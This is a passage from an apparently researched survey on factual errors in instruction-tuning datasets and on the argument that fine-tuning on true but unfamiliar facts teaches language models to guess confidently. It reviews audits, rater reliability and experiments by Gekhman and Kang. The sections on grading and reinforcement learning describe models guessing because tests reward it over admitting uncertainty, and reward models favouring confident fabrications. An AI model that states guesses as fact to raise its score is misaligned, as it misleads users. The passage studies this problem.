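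About a quarter of the claims were therefore false, in a sample picked because it was likely to contain errors. The figure does not measure the accuracy of Dolly's human answers, and it greatly overstates how often ChatGPT was wrong in general. Even after this selection, the annotators found factual errors in only 24 of the 55 answers to Dolly questions. They found none in the other 31, although the automatic checker had failed to find support for most of the claims in those answers.

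The study also gives a good idea of how long a proper audit of human answers would take. Checking a 120-word answer by hand took about an hour and a half. With a purpose-built tool, checking an answer of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes. At that speed, two people each checking the same 200 random answers from OASST1 would need 100 to 200 hours in total. They would probably need more, since OASST1 answers contain about 11.5 claims each that depend on knowledge, compared with seven in the ChatGPT set. The audit would test about 2,300 claims, which is a lot of work but feasible for a small research group.

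An automatic audit would be cheaper but would measure a low error rate poorly. The best checker that Wang and colleagues tested, which used GPT-4 and Google search, caught 80% of the false claims, but only 52% of the claims it marked as false were false. Those figures imply that it also flagged about one true claim in six. Given 1,000 claims of which 50 were false, a checker with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch 40 false claims and wrongly flag about 160 true ones, so four out of five warnings would be mistaken. The checker dates from 2023 and newer ones may do better, but any checker has this problem when false claims are rare.

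### From false claims to false answers

Error rates also depend on whether researchers count claims or answers. If a share *p* of claims is false, and errors fall independently of one another, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one false claim is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 5% of claims false, an answer of 16 claims has a 56% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

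| Share of claims that are false | Answers of 4 claims with an error | Answers of 16 claims with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% |

The same writers could produce every figure in the middle row. If researchers count answers that contain a false claim, rather than the false claims themselves, a dataset of long answers will look much worse than one of short answers, even when the writers are equally careful about each fact. Developers who cleaned the data by throwing out every 16-claim answer with a false claim in it would lose 56% of those answers to remove the 5% of claims that are false.

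Errors within an answer are unlikely to be independent. A volunteer who confuses two kings may also get the dates, the family and the country wrong. In the ChatGPT answers that Wang and colleagues checked, the average answer made seven claims, and 24% of all claims were false. If the errors were independent, about 85% of such answers would contain at least one false claim, but the annotators found false claims in only 53 of the 94 answers (56%). The gap is partly because some answers were much longer than others, but the errors were also clustered, with six answers containing more than five false claims each.

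If each answer contains 16 claims and 5% of all claims are false, the share of answers with at least one false claim could range from 5% to 80%. It would be 5% if all the errors fell in completely false answers, and 80% if no answer had more than one. An audit should therefore report both the share of claims that are false and the share of answers that contain a false claim, along with the number of claims per answer.

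### A check of model-written advice

Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, took a random sample of instruction data containing advice for students who want to study abroad, although a model had written the answers. Hosen generated the dataset in 2024 with Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, and did not check the facts before training.

Hosen later drew 40 training answers at random and had another language model check them for factual errors, with an outside source for each disputed claim. Eleven of the 40 (27.5%, 95% interval 16% to 43%) contained a clear error. When Hosen included less certain cases, such as a doubtful score requirement, the count rose to 16 (40%, 95% interval 26% to 55%). According to one answer, students might qualify for Medicare, Australia's public health system, after 12 months in the country. International students generally do not qualify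 and must hold private cover as a condition of their visa.

A single model judged all 40 answers and no person checked its verdicts, so the true rate could lie outside even these wide intervals. The prompts also made mistakes more likely, because Hosen filled templates with random combinations of countries, degrees and universities, and some of the resulting programmes don't exist. For example, one prompt asked about a master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical School, and Gemini gave entry requirements for it.

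Hosen's 27.5% is also the share of answers that contain a false claim, not the share of claims that are false. If each answer had ten claims with independent errors, a claim-level error rate of about 3% would be enough to produce it. Comparing 27.5% with the 62% from Wizard of Wikipedia doesn't show that model-written answers are more accurate than human ones, because Hosen looked for false claims and Dziri and colleagues looked for unsupported content.

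Hosen trained Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, on the advice and compared it with the untrained version on 50 new prompts. Among the answers that Hosen checked against official sources, the trained model made four confident errors and the original made none. All four matched a type of error in the training answers, including the false claim about Medicare. They are direct examples of what false training answers can do, but they do not show how often training caused an error, because Hosen chose cases where the two models' accuracy scores differed.

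### Whether raters notice mistakes

Nobody has audited OASST1, so its volunteer reviews are the main evidence that its answers are accurate. Their value depends on whether ordinary readers notice false statements, which *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gives reason to doubt. In that study, people marked errors in answers generated to vary in assertiveness. An answer's assertiveness affected the errors they reported, and they preferred more assertive answers. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

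The effect was measured on model outputs, so its size for human answers is unknown. But a volunteer who confidently writes a wrong date could also be ranked above one who gives the right date but hedges.

Rating projects with paid annotators have tried to reduce this problem. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), part of a series of rating datasets from Nvidia, annotators were instructed to focus on substance and explain their preferences in writing. A language model then classified the explanations. Only 5.9% mentioned style, while 90.1% mentioned qualities close to helpfulness and correctness. This is some evidence that the instructions worked. But a reader who trusts an answer because it sounds confident will probably write that it is correct, so the explanations can't rule out that style affected the preferences.

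The correctness ratings in these datasets do not make up for the missing audits. In *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators rated correctness from 0 to 4, but a model had written every answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) combines correctness and completeness in one score, so a low score, like a low quality rating in OASST1, does not necessarily mean that the answer contains a false claim. Annotators also had a separate box for "Contains incorrect information", which is closer to what an audit needs, but one tick covers the whole answer, however many false claims it contains.

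High agreement between raters doesn't prove that an answer is correct. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports agreement scores for correctness ranging from 0.472 to 0.793. The project collected up to five ratings for an answer and kept the three that agreed most, then removed about 10% of the samples because annotators still differed too much on helpfulness. This filtering removes careless ratings, but it can also remove the rating of the only annotator who checked the facts.

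Experts also make mistakes when checking facts. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts checked claims in long research reports that AI systems had compiled from many sources. Working alone, they correctly judged 60.8% of a set of test claims with known answers, although they reported high confidence. They did better when they could examine an AI checker's verdict and reasoning, and better still with a stronger checker. Claims in such reports are harder to verify than most of those in an OASST1 answer, so volunteers would not necessarily do as badly. But the result suggests that even a professional audit should include test claims to measure the checkers' accuracy.

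Human mistakes also differ from the ones that automatic checkers usually look for. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classified 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, including 121 for wrong words, such as Washington State for Oregon, and 79 for wrong numbers or units. About a fifth of the corrections concerned a number of the wrong size ("two tons" for 20,000 tons), a wrong unit or period, or Japanese characters that sound the same as the right ones. The researchers found only one case of these three kinds among 620 false answers from two collections of model errors.

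The researchers also put realistic errors of seven types into news articles and asked language models to find them without looking anything up. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, reached an F1 score of 52%. F1 combines the share of errors a model found with the share of its warnings that were right. The corrections came from professional journalists and include only mistakes that somebody noticed, so they can't show how often volunteers get a fact wrong. But a volunteer, like a journalist, can drop a zero when copying a figure from a reference page, and a checker tested only on model errors might miss it.

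## The argument that correct answers can teach a model to guess

An answer can be entirely accurate and still be bad training data, according to an argument that the AI researcher Leo Gao set out in December 2021. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same case in a talk in April 2023, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg restated it in an essay that month. If they are right, an audit that found no factual errors in OASST1 would still leave open whether it is safe to train on. The argument has four steps:

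1. The writer of an answer knows different things from the model.
2. The writer can't see what the model knows, so cannot fit the answer to it.
3. SFT rewards the model for matching the writer, whatever the model knows.
4. The model therefore learns when the writer answers, and not when it should itself answer.

The first step has good evidence. Becker and colleagues tested two base models and found that, for each one, about a fifth of the knowledge-dependent claims in OASST1 answers were outside the model's knowledge. The third step follows from the SFT loss, which has no term for the model's knowledge. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step.

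### Gao, Schulman and Goldberg

Gao wrote about behaviour cloning, which means training a system to copy expert demonstrations, as SFT does. An expert who already knows a subject rarely stops to ask for information. A model that copies the expert will ask just as rarely, although it knows less, and it has to fill in whatever the expert knew. Write *x* for the expert's answer and *h* for the information behind it that the model cannot see. The model's probability for the answer is then:

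$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling an answer from *P(x)* is equivalent to picking a value of *h* according to the probabilities the model assigns, then answering as if the model had observed that value. Suppose a volunteer looks up the Commodore 64 and writes that it came out in August 1982. A model that never learned the month picks a likely one and states it as flatly as the volunteer did.

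Gao thought the worst thing about this failure was that nothing in the output shows that the model guessed. Developers could in theory put everything the expert knows into the prompt, but Gao considered this impractical because so much of that knowledge is implicit.

Two months before Gao's post, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) worked through a small formal example in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's choices, but never sees the information behind them, opens each box half the time. Because the expert's choice always revealed where the prize was, the model also treats its own random choice as evidence and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. Ortega and colleagues correct this inference by treating the model's choice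 as an intervention that carries no information about the boxes. In a long answer, a similar correction might stop a model from treating a date it had just invented as evidence, but it would not supply the right date.

Schulman applied the argument to chatbots. In The Decoder's report of the talk, he describes a base model's knowledge as a graph of linked facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from it. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training on the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to give answers it already has. His other example is a question about the name of the *Star Wars* spin-off film about Han Solo. If the film is missing from the graph, training on the correct answer, *Solo*, teaches the model to answer when it does not know the answer.

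In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, which excludes creative writing and questions about a supplied text, such as Dolly's closed questions. When the model doesn't know an answer, SFT may push it to memorise that answer, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful. The model may instead generalise and produce similar answers to other questions, in which case it learns to make things up.

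Goldberg claims the argument "provably holds", but the essay contains no proof, and only experiments can show how much a model memorises and how much it generalises. A reader objected in the comments that training on "Solo" makes the model more likely to answer correctly next time. That is true for this question, but Goldberg is concerned with how the model responds when asked about a different film that it has never learned about.

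### When the writer says "I don't know"

The argument also applies in reverse. If a writer declines a question that the model could have answered, SFT trains the model to withhold something it knows. Goldberg describes this for models that copy another model's refusals. Gao argues more generally that if a model knows more than its demonstrator, it will learn to ignore the extra knowledge and perform only as well as the demonstrator. Gao considers this less dangerous than guessing, though it could lead developers to underestimate a model. Both problems can arise in one dataset, for instance if a writer knows more than the model about home computers and less about Dutch history.

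Adding refusals to the data is therefore not enough. Schulman recommended including examples in which the assistant expresses uncertainty, challenges a false premise or admits an error. According to The Decoder, he thought these examples would teach the model how to respond in these ways, but not when to do so.

### A model that copies the writers perfectly

Suppose a base model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Writers answer 90% of similar questions, always correctly, and decline the other 10% regardless of what the model knows. After SFT, the model also answers exactly 90% of questions.

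| | Answers | Declines |
|---|---|---|
| 60 questions the model knows | 54 | 6 |
| 40 questions it does not know | 36 | 4 |

Although the model was trained on answers from writers who never made a mistake, it guesses on 36 of the 40 questions whose answers it hasn't learned and doesn't answer six whose answers it has. If every guess is wrong, 36 of its 90 answers, or 40%, are false.

The loss function favours this result. Let α be the share of questions that writers answer and *q* the model's probability of answering. Counting only the decision whether to answer, the average loss is:

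$$\ell(q) = -\alpha \log q - (1-\alpha)\log(1-q)$$

This loss is smallest when *q* equals α, and it is 0.33 when both are 0.9. A more reliable model, which answers with probability 0.99 when it knows the answer and 0.01 when it doesn't, has an average loss of 1.94 across the 100 questions. This is almost six times as high, so SFT would push the model towards guessing.

People and models probably find some of the same questions hard. Suppose the writers still decline ten questions in 100, but the model doesn't know the answers to eight of those ten. A model that matched the writers would then guess on 32 of the 40 questions it doesn't know, even if it could perfectly separate what it knows from what it doesn't. OASST1 and Dolly may be less favourable than this example, because people who did not know an answer could move on to another question. If writers answered every question that stayed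 in the dataset, the model would learn to guess on all 40.

### Whether a model can detect its own ignorance

A model can decline the right questions only if its internal state differs between what it knows and what it doesn't. Schulman thought models could make this distinction at least for simple questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found signals of accuracy and uncertainty in models' internal activations. But a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacked the fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes as underexplored the question of whether a failing model lacked the knowledge it needed.

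The argument against training on unknown facts depends on the model having an internal signal of whether it knows an answer. Without this signal, the model could not treat known and unknown questions differently. It would guess wherever its training encouraged answers, and removing unknown facts from the data would help little. If the signal exists, each unknown fact pairs a confident answer with a signal that the model doesn't know it, and SFT can teach the model to ignore the signal. Training only on known facts avoids that pairing, but the model may still answer everything because it has seen no refusals.

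SFT would teach the model to use the signal well only if the signal helped to predict what the writer does. Writers would have to decline more often on questions the model doesn't know the answer to, which they could do reliably only if someone tested the model before they began. An unaided volunteer can't observe what a model knows, but developers partly can, which weakens the second step of the argument.

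### Whether a small dataset teaches only style

Instruction data is tiny compared with pre-training text, so it might change a model's manner without affecting how it handles facts. *LIMA* (2023) proposes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that fine-tuning mainly teaches the model which format to use with people. If so, a small dataset should be enough, and *LIMA* uses 1,000 prompts and answers with varied topics and a consistent style. An expert-written answer printed in *OpenScholar* (2024) reports that human judges rated LIMA's responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. This comparison shows that a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples can produce answers people like, but it does not measure how often the model guesses.

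The hypothesis can support either side. If SFT doesn't add knowledge, a model trained on the *Solo* example will not gain much knowledge of films, which is what Schulman assumed. Answering every question fluently and without hedging is also a style, and a model could learn it from very few examples. But it could learn the same style from answers it already knew. On this reading, the rate of refusals in the data matters a great deal, and whether the model already knows the facts hardly matters. Gao, Schulman and Goldberg therefore need more than this hypothesis to show that unknown facts are worse than known ones.

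Some readers of Goldberg's essay made the opposite objection, that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters works like further pre-training and can add facts as well as change behaviour. It probably can add some facts, but experiments are needed to determine how many, and after how much training.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is only partly supported. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that earlier studies show superficial methods working "to a certain degree" without establishing how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) raises the more basic problem that the hypothesis lacks precise definitions of "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats". Its supporters cite different kinds of evidence, such as how few examples are needed, how few parameters have to change,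 or how well carefully designed prompts work. A tendency to answer when unsure could count as either a format or a capability, so we can't use the hypothesis to determine whether SFT teaches guessing.

### Whether pre-training is enough

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors begin in pre-training, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore also write false ones.

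They derive a more specific result for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Let *N* be the number of training examples and sr the share of them that are the only example to answer a particular question. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate satisfies:

$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

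Here |*E*_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. If 20% of 100 million examples are birthday answers that appear only once and δ is zero, the model errs at least 18% of the time. The number of facts that appear once matters because it indicates how many others never appear.

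The setting of this theorem is much like the example with 100 questions. For each question, the text has a fixed chance of giving the true answer and otherwise says "I don't know". A model that reproduces those rates has to answer many questions whose answers it has never seen. The theorem therefore supports the idea that true answers can teach guessing, but the problem it describes arises before SFT. Gao's argument also covered pre-training, since Gao counted prompting GPT-3, a base model, as behaviour cloning on web text.

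Gao and Kalai's group describe different things when they write about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Gao wrote that imitation makes models miscalibrated, while Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training makes them calibrated and that errors follow from this. A model that gives every possible birthday a probability of 1 in 365 is calibrated in its probabilities, but when it has to write a sentence, it picks one date and states it in the same tone as a writer who knew the answer.

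Supporters of the SFT explanation can reply that pre-training explains what a model doesn't know, but not why the finished assistant guesses instead of admitting it. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Developers can teach refusals after pre-training, and SFT on confident answers may waste that opportunity.

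### Whether grading keeps models guessing

Kalai and colleagues give a second explanation for why models still guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other gave partial credit.

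If the model that can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions guesses on the other 40 and gets one in ten right, it scores 64, compared with 60 if it leaves them blank. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. At a threshold of 0.5, each error loses one point, so guessing lowers the score to 28, while leaving the 40 questions blank still scores 60.

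This does not directly contradict the argument about SFT. A test score affects a model only if developers train the model to raise it or use it to choose which version to release. If they do, a company that carefully removed facts the model didn't know from its instruction data might still end up with a model that guesses. All three causes can operate at once, so it is impossible to tell from a finished assistant's false answers alone which cause was responsible.

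A commenter on Goldberg's essay used the InstructGPT results to argue that SFT doesn't cause models to make things up. In those results, models after SFT made up information less often than the base model, and less often than models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Another commenter replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. More importantly, the measure came from tasks with a supplied text, which Goldberg excludes from the argument. The results still show that SFT doesn't increase every kind of invention.

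### Reinforcement learning as a remedy

Gao, Schulman and Goldberg saw reinforcement learning as a possible solution, because it scores answers that the model itself produces. Goldberg suggested a high score for a correct answer, a medium-low one for declining and a strongly negative one for an error. If the model never declines, there are no refusals to reward, so Goldberg would first use SFT to teach it to decline. The model may then decline too often.

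The remedy also depends on accurate scores. Schulman noted that OpenAI's reward model in 2023 predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but not how much more correct it was. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit people's preference for confident answers, so a plausible made-up answer can score higher than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues present results from OpenAI in which GPT-4, released in 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. They also cite studies in which reinforcement learning reduced false answers about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what it rewards and what researchers measure.

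Goldberg proposes getting scores more cheaply by having a model compare each generated answer with a human-written one. Crowd-written data would then act as an answer key, and its factual errors would lead the trainer to penalise correct replies. For example, the trainer would penalise a reply that correctly named the king of Holland in 1806, because Dolly's answer names the wrong man.

### Answers copied from a stronger model

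If a target answer contains a fact the model hasn't learned, the SFT loss is the same whether the answer came from a volunteer with an encyclopedia or from a larger model. The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* applies Schulman's argument to a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers trained on the Alpaca data. The answers in that data came from GPT-3.5, which had more knowledge, so they could include thousands of facts that the smaller model lacked. Schulman predicted that such models would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often.

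Goldberg adds that a copied refusal may reflect a gap in the stronger model's knowledge that the weaker one doesn't share. Kalai and colleagues also liken the dialogues in their theory to training on another model's answers. The argument implies that if two sets of true answers contain the same number of facts unknown to the model being trained, and are otherwise alike, their source should not matter. In practice, human and machine answers may still do different amounts of harm, since they may differ in how many obscure or false facts they contain.

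### Predictions that experiments can check

The argument makes several predictions about models that start from the same base:

- If every answer is true, raising the share of unknown facts in the SFT data should lead to more false answers, including on questions outside that data.
- The extra errors should mostly come on questions the model did not know before SFT. If it starts getting known questions wrong, it may have forgotten facts, which is a rival explanation.
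- Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" should reduce guessing. Adding the same number of refusals at random should reduce correct answers at about the same rate as guesses.
- The same dataset should cause more guessing in a model that knows less, provided that both models can detect what they do not know.

If fine-tuning teaches only style, the first prediction should fail when researchers hold length, tone and the number of refusals constant. If pre-training and grading explain everything, changing the facts in the SFT data should make little difference when the base model and scoring stay the same.

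Researchers also need questions that let them recognise a guess. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses concepts that don't exist, so a model that describes one as real must be making it up. In its tests, models behaved much the same way on invented concepts as on rare real ones.

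## Experiments that train on facts the model does and does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by keeping every training answer true and changing only how well the model already knew the facts. Unknown facts did little harm early in training, while the model had learned few of them. Once it had memorised these facts, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could answer before.

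### Sorting facts into four grades

Gekhman and colleagues ran the experiment on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. The data came from EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions built from the Wikidata database, typically about where a person was born or who founded a company. They kept only questions with a single correct answer.

To find out what the model knew, they put each question to it in ten different prompts. Each prompt began with four solved examples of the same kind of question, which showed the base model that it should reply with a short answer. For each prompt they took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, and 16 answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). This gave 170 answers per question. The share of correct answers estimates how likely the model is to get the question right:

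$$P_{\text{correct}}(q,a;T) = \frac{1}{10\,n_T}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{n_T}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_{ij}=a]$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* the correct answer and *â*_ij the model's *j*-th answer to the *i*-th prompt. The term in bold is 1 if the two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. The number of answers per prompt, *n*_T, is 1 for greedy answers (*T* = 0) and 16 for random ones. The two estimates determine a fact's grade.

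| Grade | Greedy answers | Random answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 25% |
| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
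| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 34% |

Scott McGrew is a journalist. The model's greedy answers included "Film director" and "Actor" but never "Journalist", so the greedy estimate is zero and the fact can't be highly known or maybe known. "Journalist" appeared among the random answers, so the fact is weakly known, which requires only one correct answer in 160.

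This definition of knowledge is generous, because weakly known facts would count as unknown under a definition that required the model to produce them reliably. But few of the facts graded unknown seem to be ones the model knew. When Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 answers that had failed the exact match, 90 were wrong, and the others were paraphrases of the correct answer or named a larger or smaller place. After training, no version of the model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

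### Accuracy falls as the model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions each and varied the share of unknown facts from 0% to 100%. Every set had the same mix of 12 question types. They trained all of the model's parameters for 50 passes over the data and measured accuracy after each pass. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model could not learn the test answers during training.

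Test accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, by up to 14 percentage points. Sets with more unknown facts also had fewer known ones, so the drop could have come from the lack of useful material rather than from the unknown facts themselves. To check, the researchers deleted the unknown facts from each set and trained on what was left. When they stopped training at the highest accuracy on a separate set of development questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models that had trained on the unknown facts did worse than those that hadn't, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

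This comparison is good evidence that training on unknown facts causes harm, because both sides used the same base model and the same known examples. The larger sets also meant more training updates, but these are unlikely to explain the harm on their own, since models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy between the early stop and the fiftieth pass.

The timing of the harm follows from how fast the model learned each kind of fact. In a set that was half known and half unknown, accuracy on the development questions peaked when the model had learned most of the known facts but only a small part of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, accuracy declined. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line relation to the results from all their training sets:

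$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

*N*_known and *N*_unknown are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned to answer correctly, and |*D*| is the size of the training set. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

When half the examples are unknown, the equation predicts that a model will score 40.6% if it has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% if it has learned the unknown facts too. The actual model scored 43.0% at the early stop and 38.8% after 50 passes. Both predictions are 2.4 points too low, but the predicted drop of 4.2 points matches the actual drop.

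The number of unknown facts a model has learned also rises with training time, so the equation alone can't separate the effects of the two. The deletion test separates them more convincingly.

The harm spread to kinds of question absent from the training data. For example, learning where obscure places are made the model worse at naming company founders. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points across seven new kinds of question.

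### Wrong answers to questions the model used to get right

Gekhman and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning, which is narrower than a false claim stated as fact. They measure it through test accuracy. They reason that the model will fail the unknown test questions whatever it trains on, so any difference in accuracy between two versions must come from questions it once knew.

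Gao, Schulman and Goldberg predicted that models would guess on questions they can't answer, but in this experiment the errors that increase are on facts the model already knew. The model also always answers, so training can't make it refuse less often. The result confirms that training on true but unfamiliar answers can make a model less accurate, but we would also expect it if training had made the model forget. Gekhman and colleagues count errors from forgetting and guessing together.

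The losses are clearest in models that trained on only one grade of fact:

| Training facts | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test questions, early stop | Highly known test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
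| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model failed almost half of the questions it had previously answered correctly every time. Weakly known facts caused similar but smaller losses. Highly known facts were safe to train on, but maybe-known facts gave higher overall accuracy, mainly because the model became better at other facts that it only sometimes recalled.

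The last row is reassuring for anyone with an unfiltered dataset. The natural mixture contains all four grades in their usual proportions, so about a third of it is unknown, but it still matched the maybe-known set at the early stop and lost only 1.7 points by the end.

### Stopping early, removing facts or replacing answers

Gekhman and colleagues tested three ways to prevent the damage. Early stopping takes the least work, since developers only need to check accuracy as they train. It is harder to use when a dataset covers many tasks, because the best time to stop may differ between them. Removing the unknown facts allows longer training without much loss of accuracy, but developers must first test the model on every fact, which took more than 15 million model runs for this dataset.

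Their third method keeps the unknown questions and changes the target answers to "I don't know". They tried it on the set that was half unknown. From the shares of questions answered and answered correctly, one can work out the results per 100 test questions:

| Target answers for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, early stop | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answers, 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
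| "I don't know", early stop | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

When training stopped early, the new targets prevented about 35 wrong answers but also about 7 correct ones. Most users would probably accept that trade. The new targets also prevented most of the decline that came with longer training. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%, although it left slightly more questions unanswered.

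### How models answer unfamiliar questions

To find out whether models learn when to guess, researchers have to look at questions the models can't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues did this with Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), which appeared at a conference in 2025.

Their explanation is that a model can lower its training loss on unfamiliar questions by learning what kind of answer usually goes with them. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess". If *U* is the set of unfamiliar training examples and *y*_i are their target answers, the best blind guess is the probability distribution *P* that solves:

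$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in U} -\log P(y_i)$$

The solution gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in *U*. If half of the unfamiliar examples have the answer B and half have C, the blind guess is B or C with equal probability, whatever the question. Kang and colleagues expected a fine-tuned model to default to this distribution for new questions it can't answer.

One experiment tested how unfamiliar training questions affect a model's answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. The first model was trained on target answers spread evenly over the four letters. The second was trained on data that kept the even spread for familiar questions but used only B or C as targets for unfamiliar ones. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even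 spread over the four letters, and the second's approached a split between B and C.

Their test on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, is closer to the problem of crowd-written answers. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 attempts, and they trained three models:

- With true answers to every question, the model gave mostly correct answers to familiar questions and more and more wrong ones as the questions became unfamiliar.
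- With "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions only, it still answered most familiar questions correctly, but increasingly said "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones.
- With the same number of "I don't know" targets placed at random, it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate.

These results fit the argument about guessing much better than a drop in accuracy on known facts would. They also support Schulman's view that refusals in the data teach a model how to decline but not when. The model can learn when to decline if the refusals match the gaps in its knowledge, which implies that it has some internal signal of what it knows.

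Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also lost 3 points, and declined when it lost none. This is because a random guess among four options scores −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. All the models had first learned to decline through SFT, as Goldberg had recommended.

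The experiments leave out facts that a model partly knows. Kang and colleagues point out that many real questions concern such facts, while their explanation covers entirely unfamiliar questions.

### Long answers

Replacing a whole answer with "I don't know" makes little sense for a biography in which the model knows most of the facts. A better training answer would leave out only the unfamiliar details, but Kang and colleagues considered such answers expensive to collect, so they used reinforcement learning for long answers instead.

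They first trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, using opening sentences from Wikipedia as target answers. They then gave 2 points for each true fact and deducted 3 for each false one. Because checking every answer with FActScore was slow and costly, a reward model predicted the points. One version of the reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5, and another from answers by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built on.

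| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5 answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on Llama 2 7B answers | 64% | 80% |

GPT-3.5 knew many facts that Llama 2 7B did not. A reward model trained on high scores for these facts learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores, including false ones. Another reward model was trained on Llama's own answers, which were usually wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so it learned to score unfamiliar claims lower. The assistant trained with this second reward model wrote fewer false facts than the SFT model and at least as many true ones. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model supplied a town, characters and actors, while the assistant said only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

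The gains are large, but all three assistants started from the same SFT data, so the comparison shows how unfamiliar facts mislead a reward model. It doesn't measure how much the biographies would have improved if the original target answers had contained only familiar facts.

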